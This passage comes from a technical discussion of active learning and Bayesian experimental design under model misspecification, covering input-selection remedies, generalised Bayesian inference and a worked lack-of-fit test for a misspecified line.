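Tang and colleagues blame training inputs that don't resemble the test inputs and a cross term in the squared error, rather than directly blaming the split between noise and epistemic uncertainty. The cross term is positive when the fitted function deviates from the model's best function in the same direction as that best function deviates from the truth.

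The first remedy gives a lower score to inputs that would make the training set less like the test set, and it did better than choosing inputs by mutual information or at random. A second version also favours inputs where the current prediction differs from that of another function trained to disagree with it. This version had the lowest error in this experiment and in two others, one on locating sources of sound and one on drug concentrations in blood.

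It is less clear why the second version succeeded. For a straight line, the cross term is exactly zero over the test inputs, because the best line's errors are uncorrelated with every linear function of x (own calculation). The second version's advantage in the first experiment must therefore have come from bringing the fitted line closer to the best one. But both versions did worse than random choice when Tang and colleagues added a cubic term to the true curve and gave little weight to resemblance.

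In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) also change the inference. They replace the likelihood with a loss, both when updating beliefs and when choosing experiments, and report better robustness to outliers and to wrong assumptions about the noise.

A few well-placed observations can also test the model directly. On the original parabola, maximizing mutual information puts all ten observations at −1 and 1. Both points have repeats, but a line can pass through any two averages, so k − d is zero and the lack-of-fit test cannot be run. Moving two of the ten observations to x = 0 raises the variance of the estimated slope by 25%, but it makes the test possible. The numerator of F then averages 1.61, which is 161 times the noise variance of 0.01, while the 5% threshold for F is 5.6 (own calculation).
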